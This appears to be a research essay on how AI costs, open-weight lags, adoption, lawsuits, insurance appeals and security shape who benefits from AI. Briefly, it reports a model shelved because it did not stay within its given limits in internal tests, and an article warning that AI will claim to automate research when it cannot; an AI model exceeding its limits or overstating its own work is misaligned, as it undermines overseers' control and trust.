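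Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They also found that the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Record scores can cost more even as computing gets cheaper, because they can require much more of it. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may therefore concentrate among users with large budgets.

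Together, the two trends give a rough idea of what a fixed budget buys over time. Suppose the best model costs $1 per question, the price of using the best model triples every year, and the price of any fixed level of performance falls fivefold every year. After a year, the best model costs $3 per question, and the performance that used to cost $1 costs 20 cents. A user who still pays $1 gets about what the best model offered five months earlier, and after two years she is ten months behind. Her answers keep improving, but only about 60% as fast as the best model's.

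This calculation roughly matches what Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, where performance at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as it did overall. Budgets mattered much less on their mathematics and coding tests. In mathematics, ten cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had three months earlier. The figures for the frontier are rough because each rests on only five to seven record-setting models.

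Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that cost is not becoming a barrier to automation. It says costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. For tasks of a length that a model completes half the time, the model costs about 3% of what human labour would, and this share hasn't risen. At that rate, a job for which a professional charges $2,000 would cost about $60 to attempt, or $120 per success, which a tenant can afford much more easily than a lawyer's fee.

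Longer tasks can't explain the whole rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, though, because they priced the same questions throughout. In their study, the extra computing went into answering more of the hard questions. Redwood's comparison with human wages also doesn't show what happens in a contest, where the tenant with $60 to spend may face a landlord with $6,000.

### The dispute over how fast prices fall

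*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute paper, finds a much less dramatic fall in prices. Zhu built a scale of ability from benchmark scores and matched 21,024 list prices to it. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for ability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. That whole fall came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

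| What the study priced | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman) | 2023–2026 | −92% |
| Running a test at a given score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024–November 2025 | −80% to −90% |
| A token at a given level of ability, whole market (Zhu) | January 2025–July 2026 | −40% |
| A token from the same model (Zhu) | January 2025–July 2026 | −7% |
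| Running the best model on the same test (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024–November 2025 | 3 to 18 times as much |

Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's main figure averages over everything on sale, including many models that a careful buyer would avoid. The two figures therefore apply to different customers. A small firm that connects its software to one model and keeps it for two years sees almost none of the fall in prices, while one that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model may see most of it.

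A token is also a poor unit, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Cost per completed task would be more useful. The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper included a result for this cost, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not show whether the cost had risen or fallen. He had measured token counts once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

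Ordinary commercial work remains largely unmeasured. Developers may train their models for well-known tests, in which case the cost of a given score would fall faster than the cost of useful work. Zhu found signs of this kind of problem in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under most of his methods it cut the estimated fall in prices by about half, because it changed the estimated gaps between models.

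### How far behind the open-weight models are

For people who want to run their own model, the relevant gap is between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Epoch AI estimates that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, which is similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not clearly grown or shrunk. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

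The lag is longer on some specialised work. The UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

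Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap on a public index could therefore be as much as eight months on new problems. The private tests may overstate the gap, however, because some companies that host open-weight models run them in a degraded form.

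A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability at a given moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. An open-weight model's lag is also shortest on its release day, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

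If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a growing gap in capability. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If it doubles every four months, an open-weight model four months behind the leader can do one-hour tasks when the leader can do two-hour tasks. A year later, it can do eight-hour tasks and the leader can do 16-hour tasks. The lag is still four months and the leader's time horizon is still twice as long, but the difference has grown from one hour to eight.

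This helps the leader in contests that depend on the difference between the two sides' abilities, but not in those that depend on the ratio. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as explaining a lease, the follower reaches the required ability four months after the leader.

### The cost of running an open-weight model

Running the best downloadable models is expensive, even when the download is free. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card has 32. Holding them takes at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece.

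Sharing a server makes large open-weight models more affordable. A $200,000 server that lasts four years costs about $137 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. That is far too much for one household, but split among a thousand it comes to 14 cents each a day, before electricity and staff. Most people will therefore use a large open-weight model through a hosting company. They will depend on that company but, unlike users of a closed model, they can move their work to another host that runs the same model.

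Smaller models avoid the problem but lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A tenant who wants full control on her own computer could therefore run a model roughly as capable as last year's best.

### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

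Unsolved mathematics is one of the few fields where researchers can count what extra spending produces. Epoch AI has a set of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a limit of $300 per problem, or at most $20,400 in total. It reportedly solved five across attempts that cost over $220,000.

If the larger figures include the smaller ones, the first two solutions cost at most $10,200 each and the next three over $66,000 each. Spending rose about elevenfold while the number of solutions rose 2.5-fold, so returns clearly diminished. If the same relationship held, doubling the budget again would produce about 30% more solutions.

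The counts are too small to trust the exact shape of this curve. Doubling the budget would seem to add only 16% if the cheap attempts had happened to solve three problems instead of two, and 60% if they had solved one. Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%. The problems were also unusual, since earlier mathematicians and models had left them unsolved.

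Extra spending can be worthwhile despite diminishing returns. If each solution is worth $20,000 to the buyer, only the first stage pays for itself. But a single solution might lead to a method worth more than the whole $220,000, in which case even the last solution would be worth its cost. An actor that can afford to spend at this rate until it finds something valuable has an advantage over one that can afford only a single $300 attempt, which on these figures has about a 3% chance of success.

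Waiting for prices to fall only partly helps. If the cost of the same performance dropped tenfold in a year, someone could repeat all the attempts for about $22,000. By then the answers would be public, which is good for mathematics, but whoever paid the high price would have the credit. In a field where results stay secret, such as drug design, the early buyer might also keep the profits.

### Do developers' leads compound?

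A rich customer can buy more answers, but a developer can use its best model to build a better one. This could create much stronger economies of scale than those that worry Buterin. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

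AI can lead the same share of a laboratory's projects while speeding up its work substantially or hardly at all. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects, all led by people, and AI makes it easy to add 35 minor ones. AI then leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 go no faster than before. Suppose instead that the original 100 projects are equally large, and AI takes over 26 of them and finishes them instantly. If the staff who led them move to the other projects, the laboratory completes its work about 1.35 times as fast.

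These figures warrant caution for other reasons. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't easily check ratings of internal projects. A reputation for being ahead also helps both companies attract customers and investors.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published an article on whether AI could automate AI research yet, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. Epoch's staff study AI and don't train frontier models, so a developer's own tasks may suit the models better.

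Cunningham and co-authors found in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. Suppose a developer gets new chips worth one month of progress. Its improved AI then finds further improvements worth r months, those lead to another r² months, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) months, which is about 1.4 months when r is 0.3 and ten months when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, each round produces at least as much progress as the one before, and progress continues without new chips.

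Below that point, feedback can still enlarge a lead. If both developers have an r of 0.3, one that would have been a month ahead without feedback is 1.4 months ahead with it. The gap grows further if the leader also has the higher r, for instance because its model is better at research. The finding means that leads should not yet grow without limit on their own, although they may already be somewhat larger than they would be without AI.

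Followers have not fallen further behind so far, as they should have if leads compounded strongly. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the best open-weight models were a year behind. Epoch put the lag at four months in 2026, though the two estimates used different methods. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers and training on their models' output, so the lag could lengthen if leaders stopped publishing and selling access to their models.

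More computing power hasn't produced a proportionate lead either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. This is only weak evidence about whole countries, because it compares two sites and Chinese developers also use other data centres.

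Leading developers can also overtake each other. According to Epoch, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, if Anthropic started with half of OpenAI's spending, it would catch up in about two and a half years. But the cost of joining the leaders is rising beyond what almost anyone else can afford. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

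### Models that only their makers can use

All these comparisons start when a model becomes available to outsiders, but its developer has it earlier. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, and warned that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. A week earlier, Reuters had reported that the company was shelving the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. By mid-November Epoch could test the successor to that model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

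The time a developer spends using a model internally before release adds to the lag of open-weight models. Suppose a developer uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that. Subscribers are then up to three months behind the developer's staff, and open-weight users are seven months behind. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, the developer's staff can give AI tasks about 1.7 times as long as subscribers can and 3.4 times as long as open-weight users can.

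Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap properly. A developer may announce an internal model's successes without its failures, for example by listing the problems it solved but not the number of attempts or the cost. Outsiders also can't tell how widely staff use the model, or whether they use it for anything except research.

Delaying a release for safety reasons can also widen the gap. A developer that holds back a dangerous model but keeps using it internally protects the public from misuse and also keeps the model's benefits to itself. Stopping internal use too would avoid that, but it would slow the developer's research, including work on making the model safe enough to release.

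## Records of use: people, firms and the disputes between them

Ordinary users can start using a model very soon after its release. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users and reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. Earlier that year, OpenAI had counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million subscribers, so only about 6% of users were paying. Firms seem to be far behind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May.

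These figures aren't comparable. OpenAI counts its own users worldwide, including those who only ask for recipes, and someone with two accounts may appear twice. The Census Bureau surveys American firms, asks about AI from any supplier, and counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000.

A fairer comparison uses surveys of people and firms in the same country at about the same time. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) provides the figures for people, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the Census survey, provides those for firms.

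| Who uses AI in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, outside work | November 2025 | 50% |
| Workers, for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Firms, each counted once | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |

The weighted figure means 32% of employees work for a firm that uses AI somewhere, whether or not they use it themselves. Yet 41% of workers say they use it for their jobs. If both surveys are accurate, many people use AI at work while their employer reports none. The Census survey leaves out government staff and the self-employed, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the figures fit Karpathy's view that individuals take up AI before their organisations do.

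### Large firms report more use than small ones

In the Census survey, large firms were more likely than small ones to report using AI, although Karpathy's argument might suggest that small firms would adopt it first because they have less bureaucracy. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows much the same pattern in August, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI.

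Some of this gap comes from the way the Census Bureau asks the question. A firm counts as a user if it uses AI in any business function, and a large firm has more people who might do so. Suppose every employee has a 2% chance of using AI in a way that their firm would report. A firm with four employees then has an 8% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 250 has a 99% chance. The real gap between large and small firms is much smaller than this, so AI use per person could even be higher in small firms, but the survey can't establish whether it is.

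The pattern also bears on Firooz and colleagues' prediction that concentration will fall as adoption spreads beyond the largest tenth of firms. About nine in ten American firms with employees have fewer than 20, so the growth in early 2026 was mostly within that top tenth. In their model, concentration peaks at 15% adoption, and whether the economy has passed that point depends on the wording of the survey. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption on that measure rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a level just under 10%. The broader question that followed gave about 18%.

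*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that most firms that use AI don't use it for much of their work, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use AI.

### More agents, but no more firms reporting a profit

Large firms are also adopting AI agents faster. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share whose organisation was using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among respondents from smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. These smaller organisations include companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations used AI regularly, so AI use was much more common in this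 sample than among the firms the Census covers.

The share of respondents who credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%. That yes-or-no measure would not show larger gains at firms that already had some. But the share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%.

Profits can stay flat even when agents save firms money. If only one bank saves $10 million by automating customer service, it can keep the money as profit, but if every bank does the same, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. In that case the first bank loses its extra profit, which was positional, while customers keep their gain. Profits could also be flat because agents save little, or because firms need longer to benefit from them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct.

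Individuals were more positive, and 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. METR's first trial with programmers showed that such impressions are unreliable.

Some organisations have used AI to gain bargaining power over their suppliers. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. This mostly helps buyers that already employ people who can maintain what they build, and it may hurt small software companies that would have sold to them.

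### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, using the internal records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its programmers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each got approved per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

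How much of that was due to AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, designed for tools that people adopt at different times, gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice. In their data, programmers needed about nine months to double their output.

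The programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request. Even if AI was responsible for the whole increase in pull requests, each additional one cost about $45 in AI charges. A firm that pays a programmer $10,000 a month can easily justify this, but a volunteer or a struggling start-up may not be able to.

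As the amount of code grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common relative to output, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But the rate of reversals would not reveal code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

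AI helped much more with new code than with old code. Adoption raised output by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This is encouraging for new firms, which have no old code to work around. Incumbents' existing systems are often an advantage because customers depend on them, but they can also make AI less useful. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the only reason for the difference.

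### Writing more software without getting more users

Programmers can write more code without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records from the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 programmers. They matched each programmer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

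| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights,

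output = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

Human effort is a complementary asset here, and the formula shows why such assets matter more as AI gets cheaper. When everyone can have as much code as they want, output depends on having people to turn it into a product. A large firm may be able to move staff from writing code to reviewing it. Someone working alone has only her own time, although her code may need less review, since a mistake in a small app harms fewer people. Demirer and colleagues did find larger effects on coding activity among programmers who had been less active before.

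The next obstacle is finding users. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover good ones. Either way, AI has made it easier to produce an app but not to reach customers, which established companies already have.

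### Why use can spread faster than results

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this kind of delay. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, however fast the models improve. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory around many small motors and retrained their workers.

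Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating the number of users as a measure of impact. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The software records support much of this account. Programmers at the company He and colleagues studied improved for months after they adopted AI, and code review became the bottleneck. But the share of the company's pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90% in little more than a year. Software firms may be able to reorganise much faster than hospitals or courts because they can test code automatically and undo most mistakes.

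Slow diffusion doesn't clearly favour either side. If it mainly holds back incumbents, as Karpathy thought, it gives ordinary users time to catch up. But a large firm can pay people to reorganise its work around AI, while the owner of a small shop has to do it after closing time. So far large firms report more use of AI, but there is little evidence that it has increased their profits.

### Newcomers, one-person businesses and customers

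The people with most to gain from AI may be missing from the official figures. The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, according to a National Academies summary. The United States has roughly 30 million businesses without employees, about five times as many as those with them. A freelance designer who uses AI all day doesn't appear in the data, and neither would most one-person start-ups. News reports can't fill that gap because journalists cover successes such as the telehealth company Medvi but seldom write about the thousands of firms that fail.

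Online marketplaces offer a better record of newcomers. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They also cite work by Goldberg and Lam on a marketplace for stock images, where AI greatly increased supply and crowded out existing sellers. Newcomers benefited, but many of the sellers they displaced were probably individual photographers and illustrators.

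Ordinary users benefit most clearly as customers. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which over 12 months and about 82 million users comes to a benefit of roughly $97 billion for 2024, far more than users paid for generative AI. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the true benefit may be lower. The estimate also measures only absolute gains, not whether AI put anyone ahead of a rival.

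### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Court records show what happens when ordinary users take AI into a dispute. In American federal courts, people without lawyers filed about 23,000 civil cases a year between 2005 and 2022, excluding prisoners' cases. They filed 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Their share of all cases rose to 16.8%, after two decades at about 11%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 cases for 2026 by May.

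Nearly all of the increase came from people who chose to sue. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. AI therefore doesn't seem to have led more people to defend themselves in federal court. But eviction cases go to state courts, which handle more than 90% of civil cases and have simpler rules. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there but have not measured it.

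Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the figures can't prove that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy accept that their study is descriptive, but they have good circumstantial evidence. The increase occurred in almost every state. It was concentrated in simple types of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was almost absent in fields such as patents. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, an AI detector flagged only one of the 800 from before ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those from early 2026.

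Another study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), suggests that AI-written complaints may not explain the whole rise. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, so the increase made up about 35% of the later cases. But in the two case categories the study examined closely, the share of complaints with an AI-like style rose by only about 10 percentage points. Either AI often helps without leaving detectable traces, for instance by telling people that they have a claim, or something else also encouraged them to sue.

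These plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that wins are still very rare.

Cohen-Sasson looked at complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court template. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with an AI-like style and 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-like complaints contained more legal citations. Among the cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about three of 47 in the AI-like group and 28 of 333 in the other. There were too few wins to show whether AI affects the chance of winning.

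The dismissal rate can rise even if AI makes no one's case worse, because AI may encourage more people with weaker claims to sue. Suppose 1,000 people would sue without AI, and 40 of them would win. If AI leads another 500 to sue and ten of them win, the success rate falls from 4% to 3.3%, but ten more people have won. The other 490 may have paid a $405 filing fee and spent months on their cases without any benefit, unless they valued having a court consider their complaint. Cohen-Sasson found some support for this explanation, since 79% of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the rest. Judging by fee waivers, which they received about as often as other plaintiffs, these newcomers were not especially poor.

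The courts now have much more to do. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) per court in their first six months than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, which implies that cases per court rose by nearly 90%. Cases did not take longer to finish, so judges and clerks seem to have absorbed the extra work so far.

### Appeals against health insurers

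In health insurance, people rarely contest a denied claim. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed about 263,000 of them, roughly three in every 1,000. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its own counts give 63%. By either figure, about a third of appeals changed the decision.

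Success rates vary widely between types of dispute. Stanford HAI cites a study of private Medicare plans that found nearly 82% of appeals overturned a refusal to approve treatment in advance. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the millions who did not appeal would probably have won less often. Many of them had little reason to appeal, because their plan excluded the treatment or the doctor had sent the same bill twice.

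AI could increase the number of appeals by writing the letters and by telling people that they have the right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed that they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert. If 3% of denials led to an appeal instead of 0.3%, and only 15% of those appeals succeeded, about 380,000 people would win instead of about 97,000.

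Companies already sell this service. Claimable, which uses a language model to write appeals, says over 80% of them succeed. Its competitor Counterforce Health claims 70% to 75%. IntuitionLabs, which relays both figures, advises readers to treat them as marketing. The companies' customers may have had unusually strong cases, and nobody has compared them with similar patients who wrote their own letters.

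Easier appeals could also change how insurers behave. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $500 each. If three customers appeal and win, it still saves $498,500. If 300 do, it saves $350,000, or $290,000 if each appeal costs $200 to handle. The insurer then has more reason to get the decision right the first time, which would help even the customers who never appeal.

That incentive weakens if the insurer can also answer cheaply. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, insurers already use AI to process and deny claims faster, while hospitals and doctors use it to manage appeals. Another AI system may therefore process a patient's AI-written letter. The patient could still win if her policy clearly covers the treatment, particularly if an independent reviewer makes the final decision. But in 2024, patients with HealthCare.gov plans took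 only about 6,000 cases to independent review.

### When everyone complains at once

The benefits of a cheap complaint go to the person who makes it, but everyone in the queue shares the delay. A standard formula for queues with random arrivals puts the average time to deal with a case at

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A court that can decide 100 motions a month takes an average of a day and a half to decide each one when 80 arrive a month, and six days when 95 arrive. In this example, 19% more work makes the average wait four times as long. Delay also hurts some people more than others. A tenant without heating may be less able to wait for a hearing than a landlord who is owed rent.

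An institution that can't keep up with complaints may make complaining harder again. Shah and Levy recount that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in February 2023, after AI-written stories had raised them to about five times the usual number. The closure also shut out honest writers. Federal courts can't close to new cases in this way, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. The courts could demand more paperwork or penalise false citations, but new hurdles tend to be easiest for people who can afford a lawyer.

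In November 2025 The Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to write policy-based objections to building plans. It could help residents who can't afford a consultant, but it could also overwhelm small planning departments with long letters. The article doesn't show how many objections the service has produced or whether any have stopped a building.

### Platforms that refuse to deal with an agent

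A private company can shut an agent out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, claiming that the assistant passed itself off as an ordinary browser and entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the assistant was acting for the customer, who had given permission, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing her advertisements.

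The dispute is about whether the customer's permission is enough or Amazon's is needed too. Amazon can reasonably want to know which visitors are machines, since an agent might order the wrong goods or expose a customer's payment details. But it also earns money from advertising and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so it gains if customers can't bring a rival one. A customer who ran an open-weight model on her own computer would still need Amazon to let it into the shop. Otherwise, she can buy from other shops if they accept her agent, or compare the prices herself.

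## Whether the weaker side can defend itself

Amazon can keep a shopper's agent out of its store, but neither Amazon nor a government can read a well-encrypted message by guessing its key. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Ten extra bits multiply that number by 1,024, enough to offset a 1,000-fold increase in an attacker's computing power. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years.

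Encryption is the clearest case of asymmetric defence, because a little extra work for the defender creates far more for the attacker. AES, the most widely used cipher, needs about 40% more work with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one, but an exhaustive search for the key takes 2^128 times as long. An ordinary user's phone can use the same cipher as a bank. If AI made an attacker's computing a million times cheaper, adding 20 bits to the key would raise the cost of an exhaustive search back to about what it was.

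A mathematical shortcut would change that. Nobody has proved that AES lacks one, and a large quantum computer would break several common methods of exchanging keys. But attackers rarely need a shortcut, because they can go round the encryption. Someone who takes over a phone through faulty software can read the messages on its screen. If the owner protects her key with one of the million most common passwords, an attacker needs no more guesses than a 20-bit key would take. A caller claiming to be from her bank may persuade her to read out the password.

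Encryption also protects only information, so it can't stop an eviction or make an insurer pay a claim. The weaker side's safety therefore depends heavily on software and people, which are much harder to protect than a message.

### When more effort helps the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them at random, and the defender's effort finds and fixes D of them. As long as neither finds more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with

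S = A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they seldom find the same flaws, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker with less. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A defender who finds all ten flaws is safe however much effort the attacker makes. A small nuclear arsenal can be sufficient in the same way. But if a small firm keeps finding two flaws while its attackers improve from two to ten, its exposure will rise from 1.6 flaws to eight.

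The same pattern should appear in other conflicts if four conditions hold. First, fully covering a weak point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can cover every weak point with enough effort. Third, until every weak point is covered, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack succeeds if it gets through at least one gap and fails otherwise.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every weak point. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, one missile gets through in an attack of ten and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. More spending on both sides then always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left deception, such as fraudulent emails, for later work. Deception may resemble missile defence more than software, because a company can fix a software flaw permanently but can't make its staff immune to every new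 false story.

Their model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If AI doubled both the number of flaws in a system and the number each side finds, the attacker would end up with twice as many flaws. This is a worry because Demirer and colleagues found that AI helps programmers write far more code.

Equal access to AI could help the defender in another way. The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but two copies of the same model may find many of the same flaws. If they always found the same ones, a defender who searched as hard as the attacker would find every flaw the attacker found. An attacker with a better model could still find flaws that the defender's model missed.

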